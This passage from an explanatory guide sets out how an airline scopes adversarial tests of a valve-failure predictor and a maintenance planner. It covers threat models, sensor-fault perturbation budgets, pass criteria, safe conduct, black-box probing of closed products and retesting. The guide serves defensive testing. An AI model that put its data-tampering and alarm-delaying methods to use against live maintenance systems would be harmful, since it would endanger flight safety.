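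The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter treatment. It told Halldale that AI in maintenance should meet the same standards as any other civil aviation system, and that systems are unsuitable if people cannot understand how they make decisions. A good average result is less reassuring if the tool can deteriorate unnoticed, as in the earlier dirty-lens example. Even EASA accepts that just placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

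The pilots' demand for equal standards could change little for tools on the ground, though, because conventional planning software generally doesn't need its own certificate. Southwest's 2022 breakdown involved conventional scheduling software, so AI-specific requirements would not have covered it. Rules based on the harm a wrong output could cause would cover that kind of software and could still exempt low-risk AI tools.

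Much of the disagreement depends on whether the human or automatic check is independent. An airline can investigate this by running the wrong-date test described earlier or giving inspectors photographs in which the software missed real damage. EASA's lighter treatment is reasonable if the checks reliably catch such errors. Otherwise, the airline is relying on the tool, even if its procedures call the output advice.

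## How is such a test scoped, step by step?

To scope an adversarial test, a tester starts from a decision that staff make with the system's output and works back to the data that could change that decision. The tester makes ten choices in this order: the decision, the system boundary, the harms, the operating conditions, the threat model, the perturbation budget, the pass criteria, the sample size, the rules for safe conduct, and the events that trigger a retest. A tester who starts with the perturbation budget cannot know whether a change of that size could affect anyone's decision.

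The example airline has 60 aircraft and has had 14 confirmed valve failures in five years. It uses a learned model to predict valve failures and a conventional optimiser to plan each night's maintenance. All numbers for this airline are invented.

### What published guidance offers

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) divides a test into 15 steps. Five cover preparation, including contracts, the test environment and the route for escalating problems. Five cover the attacks, and five cover reporting, repairs and follow-up. The preparation and follow-up steps suit an airline well, but the attack steps fit badly because the institute wrote them for systems built on language models and concentrates on malicious prompts. An airline can still use one idea from the attack steps, which is to work out what could go wrong before working out how someone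 might cause it.

AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, has published a non-binding guide to the cybersecurity requirements of the EU AI Act. Under the guide, a company first lists its assets, such as data and models, and the people who work with them. It then records in a matrix who can access what, and builds a threat model for each combination of person, asset and vulnerability. An airline can use this matrix almost unchanged.

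But AESIA leaves accuracy, robustness and accidental changes to training data to companion guides, so a company that used only this guide would overlook worn sensors. The guide's worked examples are a system that grants public aid and one that records attendance at work. It also suggests removing input values outside the expected range to limit an attacker's control, but on an aircraft those values may be evidence that a valve is failing. AESIA says such processing should not compromise accuracy, and an airline could test this by checking whether the filter removes any readings from its 14 failures.

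Both guides cover models that learn from data, so they help little with a solver. EASA also limits Issue 02 of its concept paper to machine learning, so it applies to the valve predictor but not the planner. The ISO/IEC technical specification TS 42119-2 (2025) is easier to apply to both tools because testers choose their techniques based on the risks. A planned companion specification from ISO/IEC is meant to give "technology-agnostic guidance" on red teaming.

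### Which decision, and which parts of the system?

The airline replaces a valve when the model predicts 40 or fewer remaining flights. Getting a new valve and a hangar slot takes up to 20 flights, or about five days. The decision under test is therefore whether to order a replacement while the valve still has at least 20 flights left. For the planner, the decision under test is which aircraft go into the hangar each night.

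If the tester instead chooses the model's accuracy, an attack that raises a prediction from 90 flights to 140 will look dramatic, even though the airline would leave the valve in place either way.

The system boundary should include every step that could change the decision or correct an error. For the valve predictor, that includes the sensors, the download from the aircraft, the database, the model and the engineer who reviews alarms. For the planner, it includes the due dates, the solver, the legality check and the person who accepts the plan. If the boundary is too narrow, the test will miss errors such as a record attached to the wrong aircraft. It may also exaggerate a weakness that a later check would catch.

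This test excludes the airline's crew scheduler, its language-model assistant and its predictors for other components. It also excludes attempts to break into the network, which the airline's penetration testers handle. Where the threat model includes a stolen login, the testers assume that an attacker already has it.

### Harms and operating conditions

The tester next ranks the harms by severity. For this fleet, the order is:

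- an aircraft flies past a mandatory inspection, which may be the last chance to find a crack
- a valve fails in service without a timely alarm, which may force a diversion
- mechanics replace a healthy valve
- the planner produces a needlessly expensive plan

Ranking by frequency would give a different order. The fleet has about three valve failures a year and might have 36 false alarms. A tester who used this ranking would spend most of their time on false alarms and could recommend a less sensitive model, which would miss more failures.

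Each tool also needs an operational design domain. For the predictor, this might be one aircraft type, outside temperatures from −30 to 45 °C, and flights missing no more than 10% of their readings. For the planner, it might be up to eight aircraft out of service at once. Outside these limits, the airline goes back to fixed inspection intervals or manual planning.

The tester can check the limits against past records. Suppose 98% of last year's flights fell inside them, but 3 of the 14 valve failures happened on the other 2%, mostly on very cold mornings. The limits would then exclude the conditions in which valves are most likely to fail. If the limits are too wide, the tester will waste time on conditions the airline never encounters.

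### Who could alter which data?

The table adapts AESIA's matrix to the fleet. AESIA lists people only, so the table adds a row for a faulty sensor.

| Who or what | Can alter | Cannot alter | Included in this test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | Its own readings | Any other data | Yes |
| Planner who makes a typing error | Due dates and hangar slots | Sensor readings | Yes |
| Someone with a stolen database login | Downloaded readings, old and new | The model, the alarm threshold and the recorder on the aircraft | Yes |
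| Workshop contractor | Findings used to retrain the model | The current model | No, the airline will test this before the next retraining |
| Software supplier | The model and its updates | The signed maintenance log | No, the contract and update checks cover this |

The "cannot alter" column is as important as the others because without it, the test may miss an easier attack. If the stolen login also gave access to the valve predictor's alarm threshold, an attacker could set it to zero and would have no reason to alter any readings. The tester should therefore try the login on a copy of the system instead of relying on a written list of permissions.

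An attacker may also aim only to cause disruption, as in the tests by Arunkumar and colleagues, where the attacker forced referrals to planners. For this fleet, the equivalent is triggering enough false alarms to fill the hangar.

### A perturbation budget in physical units

Each row of the threat model needs its own budget. For a healthy sensor, the budget comes from the tolerance on its data sheet. For a faulty sensor, it comes from the errors the workshop has measured. For an attacker, it depends on what the database will accept.

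Suppose the valve predictor uses the pressure beyond the valve, the air temperature and the time the valve takes to open. The workshop has measured the errors of 40 removed pressure sensors, and 38 were off by 12 kPa or less. The tester uses 12 kPa as the limit for a single fault and tests the two larger errors separately. These sensors are not a fair sample, though, because mechanics mostly remove sensors whose errors somebody noticed. Checking a random sample of sensors still in service would show how common smaller errors are.

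| Sensor | Tolerance of a healthy sensor | Limit for a faulty sensor | Range the database accepts | Change allowed by a normalised budget of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 4 kPa | 12 kPa | 100–400 kPa | 6 kPa |
| Temperature | 2 °C | 8 °C | 50–300 °C | 5 °C |
| Opening time | 0.1 s | 0.5 s | 0–15 s | 0.5 s |

In the last column, the tester uses one normalised budget for every sensor, as Arunkumar and colleagues and most other researchers who attack engine models do. The budget is 5% of each sensor's range in the training data, and those ranges are 120 kPa, 100 °C and 10 seconds.

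The normalised budget allows only half of the pressure error the workshop recorded, but all of the recorded error in opening time. Suppose the prediction rises by half a flight for each extra kPa or degree, and by one flight for each extra tenth of a second. Under the limits for faulty sensors, a pressure fault delays the alarm by 6 flights, a timing fault by 5 and a temperature fault by 4. Under the normalised budget, the delays are 3, 5 and 2.5 flights. The tester would wrongly conclude that opening time is the greatest weakness, and the airline might fix the wrong sensor first.

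A normalised budget also depends on irrelevant records. The opening times range over 10 seconds only because one badly stuck valve took that long to open. If the next training set included a valve that took twice as long, the same 0.05 would allow a change of about one second, even though the sensor had not changed. Normalised budgets are still useful for comparing two models on the same data.

The budget should also state how many sensors can be wrong together. Suppose one of the 14 alarms came with 27 flights left. A pressure fault of 12 kPa would delay that alarm until 21 were left, which is still enough time to arrange a replacement. If the other two sensors were also at the edge of their normal tolerance, each would delay the alarm by another flight, leaving 19, which is too few. A reasonable budget for this fleet is therefore one faulty sensor with every other sensor within tolerance.

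An attacker who can write any pressure from 100 to 400 kPa can substitute a healthy valve's readings, which would fool any model. It is more useful to test instead how quickly the airline would notice the change, for example by comparing its database with the recorder on the aircraft.

### Pass criteria and sample size

The tester should write the pass criteria before the first run and state them in the units used for the decision, for example "at least 20 flights of warning". "An average error below 10%" is not a usable criterion, because the average can stay low even if one alarm comes too late.

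Criteria from one system may be meaningless for another. Arunkumar and colleagues found this when they moved from simulated engines to the Porto metro, where predictions never exceed 14 days. Under the engines' decision limits of 25 and 60, every prediction would have been in the most urgent group, so every attack would have had a measured success rate of zero, however weak the defence.

Every criterion for missed failures needs a matching one for false alarms, since a model that always gives an alarm never misses a failure. This airline's hangar can handle three unneeded valve replacements a month, so the limit is 36 false alarms a year, or 0.04% of the fleet's 90,000 annual flights. If the software can also refer cases to a person, the tester needs a separate limit on referrals. Arunkumar and colleagues report wrong decisions and referrals separately on unaltered data, because a single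 figure would make a defence that avoids mistakes by referring cases look better than it is.

Making a check stricter may bring little benefit for its cost. In one version of their history check, Arunkumar and colleagues raised the target rate for referring normal estimates from 5% to 20%. The actual rate rose from 3.0% to 16.5%, and the added cost per decision from $1.33 to $7.44. A persistent attacker could still cause false alarms in 77.5% of cases, down from 86.8%. An airline that set a limit only on successful attacks might accept this change without noticing the extra work it created.

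The number of real failures is fixed at 14, which limits what the airline can conclude about the miss rate. The tester can still choose how thoroughly to search each record. With 3 sensors, 2 directions, 10 fault sizes and 5 starting flights, there are 300 single faults per failure, or 4,200 in all. Running them all at two seconds each takes less than two and a half hours.

To test combinations of faults, the tester needs a search algorithm and some evidence that it works. One way to get that evidence is to plant a weakness in a copy of the model and count how often the search finds it. If each search has a 20% chance of finding the weakness, 20 independent searches will all miss it only 1.2% of the time. If the chance is 5%, they will all miss it 36% of the time, so 20 searches are too few.

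The planner is much slower to test. If the solver runs for ten minutes each night, testing one wrong due date for each of 60 aircraft on every night of a year would take 152 days of computing. Testing thirty nights would take 12.5 days, or about three days on four identical computers. The tester might choose the ten busiest nights, the ten with the most aircraft out of service and ten at random.

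Results can also vary between runs on the same input. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends deciding in advance how often to repeat an attack and what counts as success. Its advice is for language models, but the same approach suits any solver that makes random choices. The tester could repeat each suspicious night five times and report how many runs failed.

### The tests for this fleet

The table lists the five tests in order of priority.

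| Test | Harm | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Add 100 flight hours to one aircraft's inspection limit, for each aircraft on 30 nights | Missed inspection | The airline's checks reject every plan that exceeds a true limit |
| Add one sensor fault to the 14 failure records, with the other sensors within tolerance | Missed valve failure | All 14 alarms come with at least 20 flights left |
| Replace a failing valve's readings in a copy of the database | Missed valve failure | The comparison with the aircraft's recorder finds every change within 4 flights |
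| Run the predictor on a year of healthy flights, then add single sensor faults | Unneeded replacement | No more than 36 false alarms without added faults, and no more than one replacement per faulty sensor |
| Give the planner an extra hangar slot on the same 30 nights | Needless cost | No plan costs over 1% more than the original |

The airline tests for the wrong due date first because it could cause the most severe harm and because the legality check may read the same wrong record. If time runs short, the airline should drop the last test rather than run all five superficially.

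The second test has a strict criterion because each late alarm is a specific weakness that engineers can reproduce. A criterion of 13 out of 14 would let the airline ignore one of these weaknesses. The last criterion allows a 1% difference because the solver stops after ten minutes, and a difference that small may be due to chance.

### Running the test safely

The testers should work on copied data, on computers that cannot write to the live maintenance system. A label such as "TEST" in every altered serial number makes stray records easy to find. After the test, someone should search the live system for that label and delete the altered copies.

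The Japan AI Safety Institute says tests can run on the live system, a staging system that closely resembles it, or the development system. For an airline, a staging system is usually the best choice. A false reading in the live system could lead mechanics to leave a failing valve in place, and a false due date could ground an aircraft.

The copy has to match the live system closely. AESIA warns about differences between development, test and production environments and suggests packaging the software so that it runs the same way everywhere. Packaging may not be enough for a solver with a time limit. If the test computer is twice as fast as the live one, it can do in ten minutes what the live one does in about 20, so it may find a good plan on a night when the live system would not.

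The airline can also run the software in parallel, giving a second copy the same live data but sending its output only to the testers. This reveals problems that old files may not contain, such as late downloads. The testers can alter the data going into the second copy, as long as the live system still receives the original.

Everyone should agree in advance on when to stop the test. For this fleet, the testers stop if an altered record appears in the live system, if a test account turns out to have permission to change live data, or if the test slows down the nightly planner. One named person on each shift has the authority to stop the test, and the testers practise stopping before they begin.

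The testers may also discover a real fault. Suppose they compare the due dates with the signed maintenance logs and find that an aircraft has 40 hours left, while the database shows 140. They should phone the duty maintenance controller immediately, because a final report could arrive weeks after the aircraft passes its limit. The controller then checks the logs and decides what to do. The testers should not correct the live record themselves, since they could be wrong and the airline needs a proper record of the change.

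### Who should do the testing?

The developer can test with the least effort, because its staff have access to the model's internals and can run gradient attacks. But they may share the assumptions that caused a weakness, and they have a reason to choose easy tests. Airline engineers know which faults are plausible and how planners respond to an alarm, but few of them know how to write an attack algorithm. An outside team can bring that skill and more independence, but it may waste time testing readings that no valve could produce.

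For this fleet, it's probably best to divide the work. Airline engineers choose the harms to look for, the budgets and the pass criteria. The outside team runs the searches, and the developer provides access and fixes what the team finds. The Japan AI Safety Institute similarly recommends that the people who plan and run the attacks be independent of the manager responsible for the system, who supplies information and handles the repairs. It also recommends including experts in the field, such as doctors for healthcare. For the valve predictor, that would be a mechanic who has replaced these valves.

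AESIA describes a less independent approach, in which a company's "red team" attacks the model that its "blue team" develops. This is useful for frequent testing but gives a buyer less assurance. The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 encourages independent testing, according to HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard*. HackerOne sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in emphasising that point. HackerOne also reports that the standard calls for a security test before release and another by the operator before deployment. The operator's test matters for an airline because the supplier may never have seen the airline's sensors or database permissions.

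Whoever runs the test, the developer should not train the model on the test cases and then use the same cases to show that the model has improved, though having only 14 failures makes this tempting. After the developer uses a failure record to fix a weakness, the airline can still use that record to check the repair, but not as independent evidence that the model has improved.

### How can an airline test a closed product?

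An airline that buys a closed product cannot inspect the model, but it can often send the product data and read the answers, which is enough to run most of the tests. Suppose the product reports only whether there is an alarm. To find the smallest pressure error that makes an alarm late, the tester first tries 6 kPa, halfway to the limit of 12. If the alarm still comes in time, the tester tries 9 next, and otherwise 3. By halving the range with each trial, the tester can find the error to within 0.1 kPa in seven trials.

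Testing 14 failures, 3 sensors and 2 directions in this way takes 588 trials, or about ten hours at one a minute. The method assumes that if an error prevents a timely alarm, every larger error does too, so the tester should also try a few larger values. If the supplier provides the predicted number of flights as well as the alarm, the search can be faster and can cover combinations of sensors.

The airline should ask for documents too. The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests collecting system diagrams, a list of software components and the results of other organisations' tests. Under AESIA's guide, the supplier of a high-risk system should list the system's vulnerabilities and security controls in the user manual. The airline can use these documents to decide what to test, but they don't show that the controls work with its own data.

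Most of this depends on the contract. AESIA recommends clauses that require regular audits and let the customer see the results, along with deadlines for fixing critical vulnerabilities. An airline should also ask for:

- permission to send altered data to a test account
- a fixed software version for the duration of the test
- notice before any update to the model or solver
- the raw prediction as well as the alarm

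If the supplier refuses to let the airline test the product, the airline can test only its own part of the process, such as the data checks and the legality check. It should then rely on the product only where an independent inspection would catch a mistake. A supplier's statement that it has "red-teamed" the product is not a substitute, because the supplier may have tested only the chat assistant.

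### When should the airline test again?

A test result applies to one version of a system, used in one way. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends retesting after retraining, after changes to security measures, and when the data begin to drift. In one of AESIA's examples, the supplier runs automated attacks every time developers change the model. In another, the supplier holds internal reviews every quarter and an external audit every year.

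An airline needs some additional triggers that these guides don't mention:

- a new valve part number, sensor type or engine variant
- new routes outside the tested range of temperatures
- a change to the solver's time limit, costs or rules
- a valve failure that the model missed
- a decision to use the predictions to lengthen inspection intervals

The last change may matter most, although the software stays the same, because fewer inspections remain to catch a missed failure.

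For slow changes, the airline needs a threshold for retesting. It might retest if the fleet's average pressure reading from healthy valves moves by more than 4 kPa, the tolerance of a single sensor. Random sensor errors should mostly cancel out in an average over 60 aircraft, so a shift that large suggests a common cause.

After a small update, the airline can rerun just the cases that caused failures before, which may take only an hour. If it retrains the model or installs a new solver version, it needs to search for failures again.

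### Does a limited scope give false assurance?

Critics of narrow tests can object that an attacker need not stay within the tester's limits. A model might pass every test with one faulty sensor and fail when two are wrong. Managers may then read "passed adversarial testing" in a summary and lengthen the inspection intervals. The Japan AI Safety Institute also says the scope should cover the whole system rather than specific parts or attacks, although it lets testers divide a large system into stages.

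But nobody can finish an unlimited test. The earlier catalogue for 14 sensors contained 21,000 single faults. There are about 1.5 trillion ways to combine three of them, and testing them all would take 49 years at 1,000 trials a second. The results would also be hard to interpret, because every model fails if the tester can swap in a healthy valve's record.

The objection is therefore mainly a reason to report the limits honestly. If the predictor passes the second test, the airline may claim:

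> The search tried single sensor faults within the stated limits, with the other sensors within tolerance. For the tested version, it found none that left less than 20 flights of warning before any of the 14 recorded failures.

It may not claim that the predictor is secure, or that it will catch 95% of future failures. The Japan AI Safety Institute also warns that real attackers may succeed even if every attack in a test fails, since testers have limited time and resources.

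The report should list each exclusion, explain the reason for it, and name the person responsible. For this fleet, the head of maintenance data might be responsible for testing the contractor's records before the next retraining. The airline could also reserve a fifth of the testers' time for investigating anything suspicious outside the test's agreed limits. If the testers discover that two slightly faulty sensors can silence an alarm, the airline should investigate, even though the predictor has met all the written criteria.
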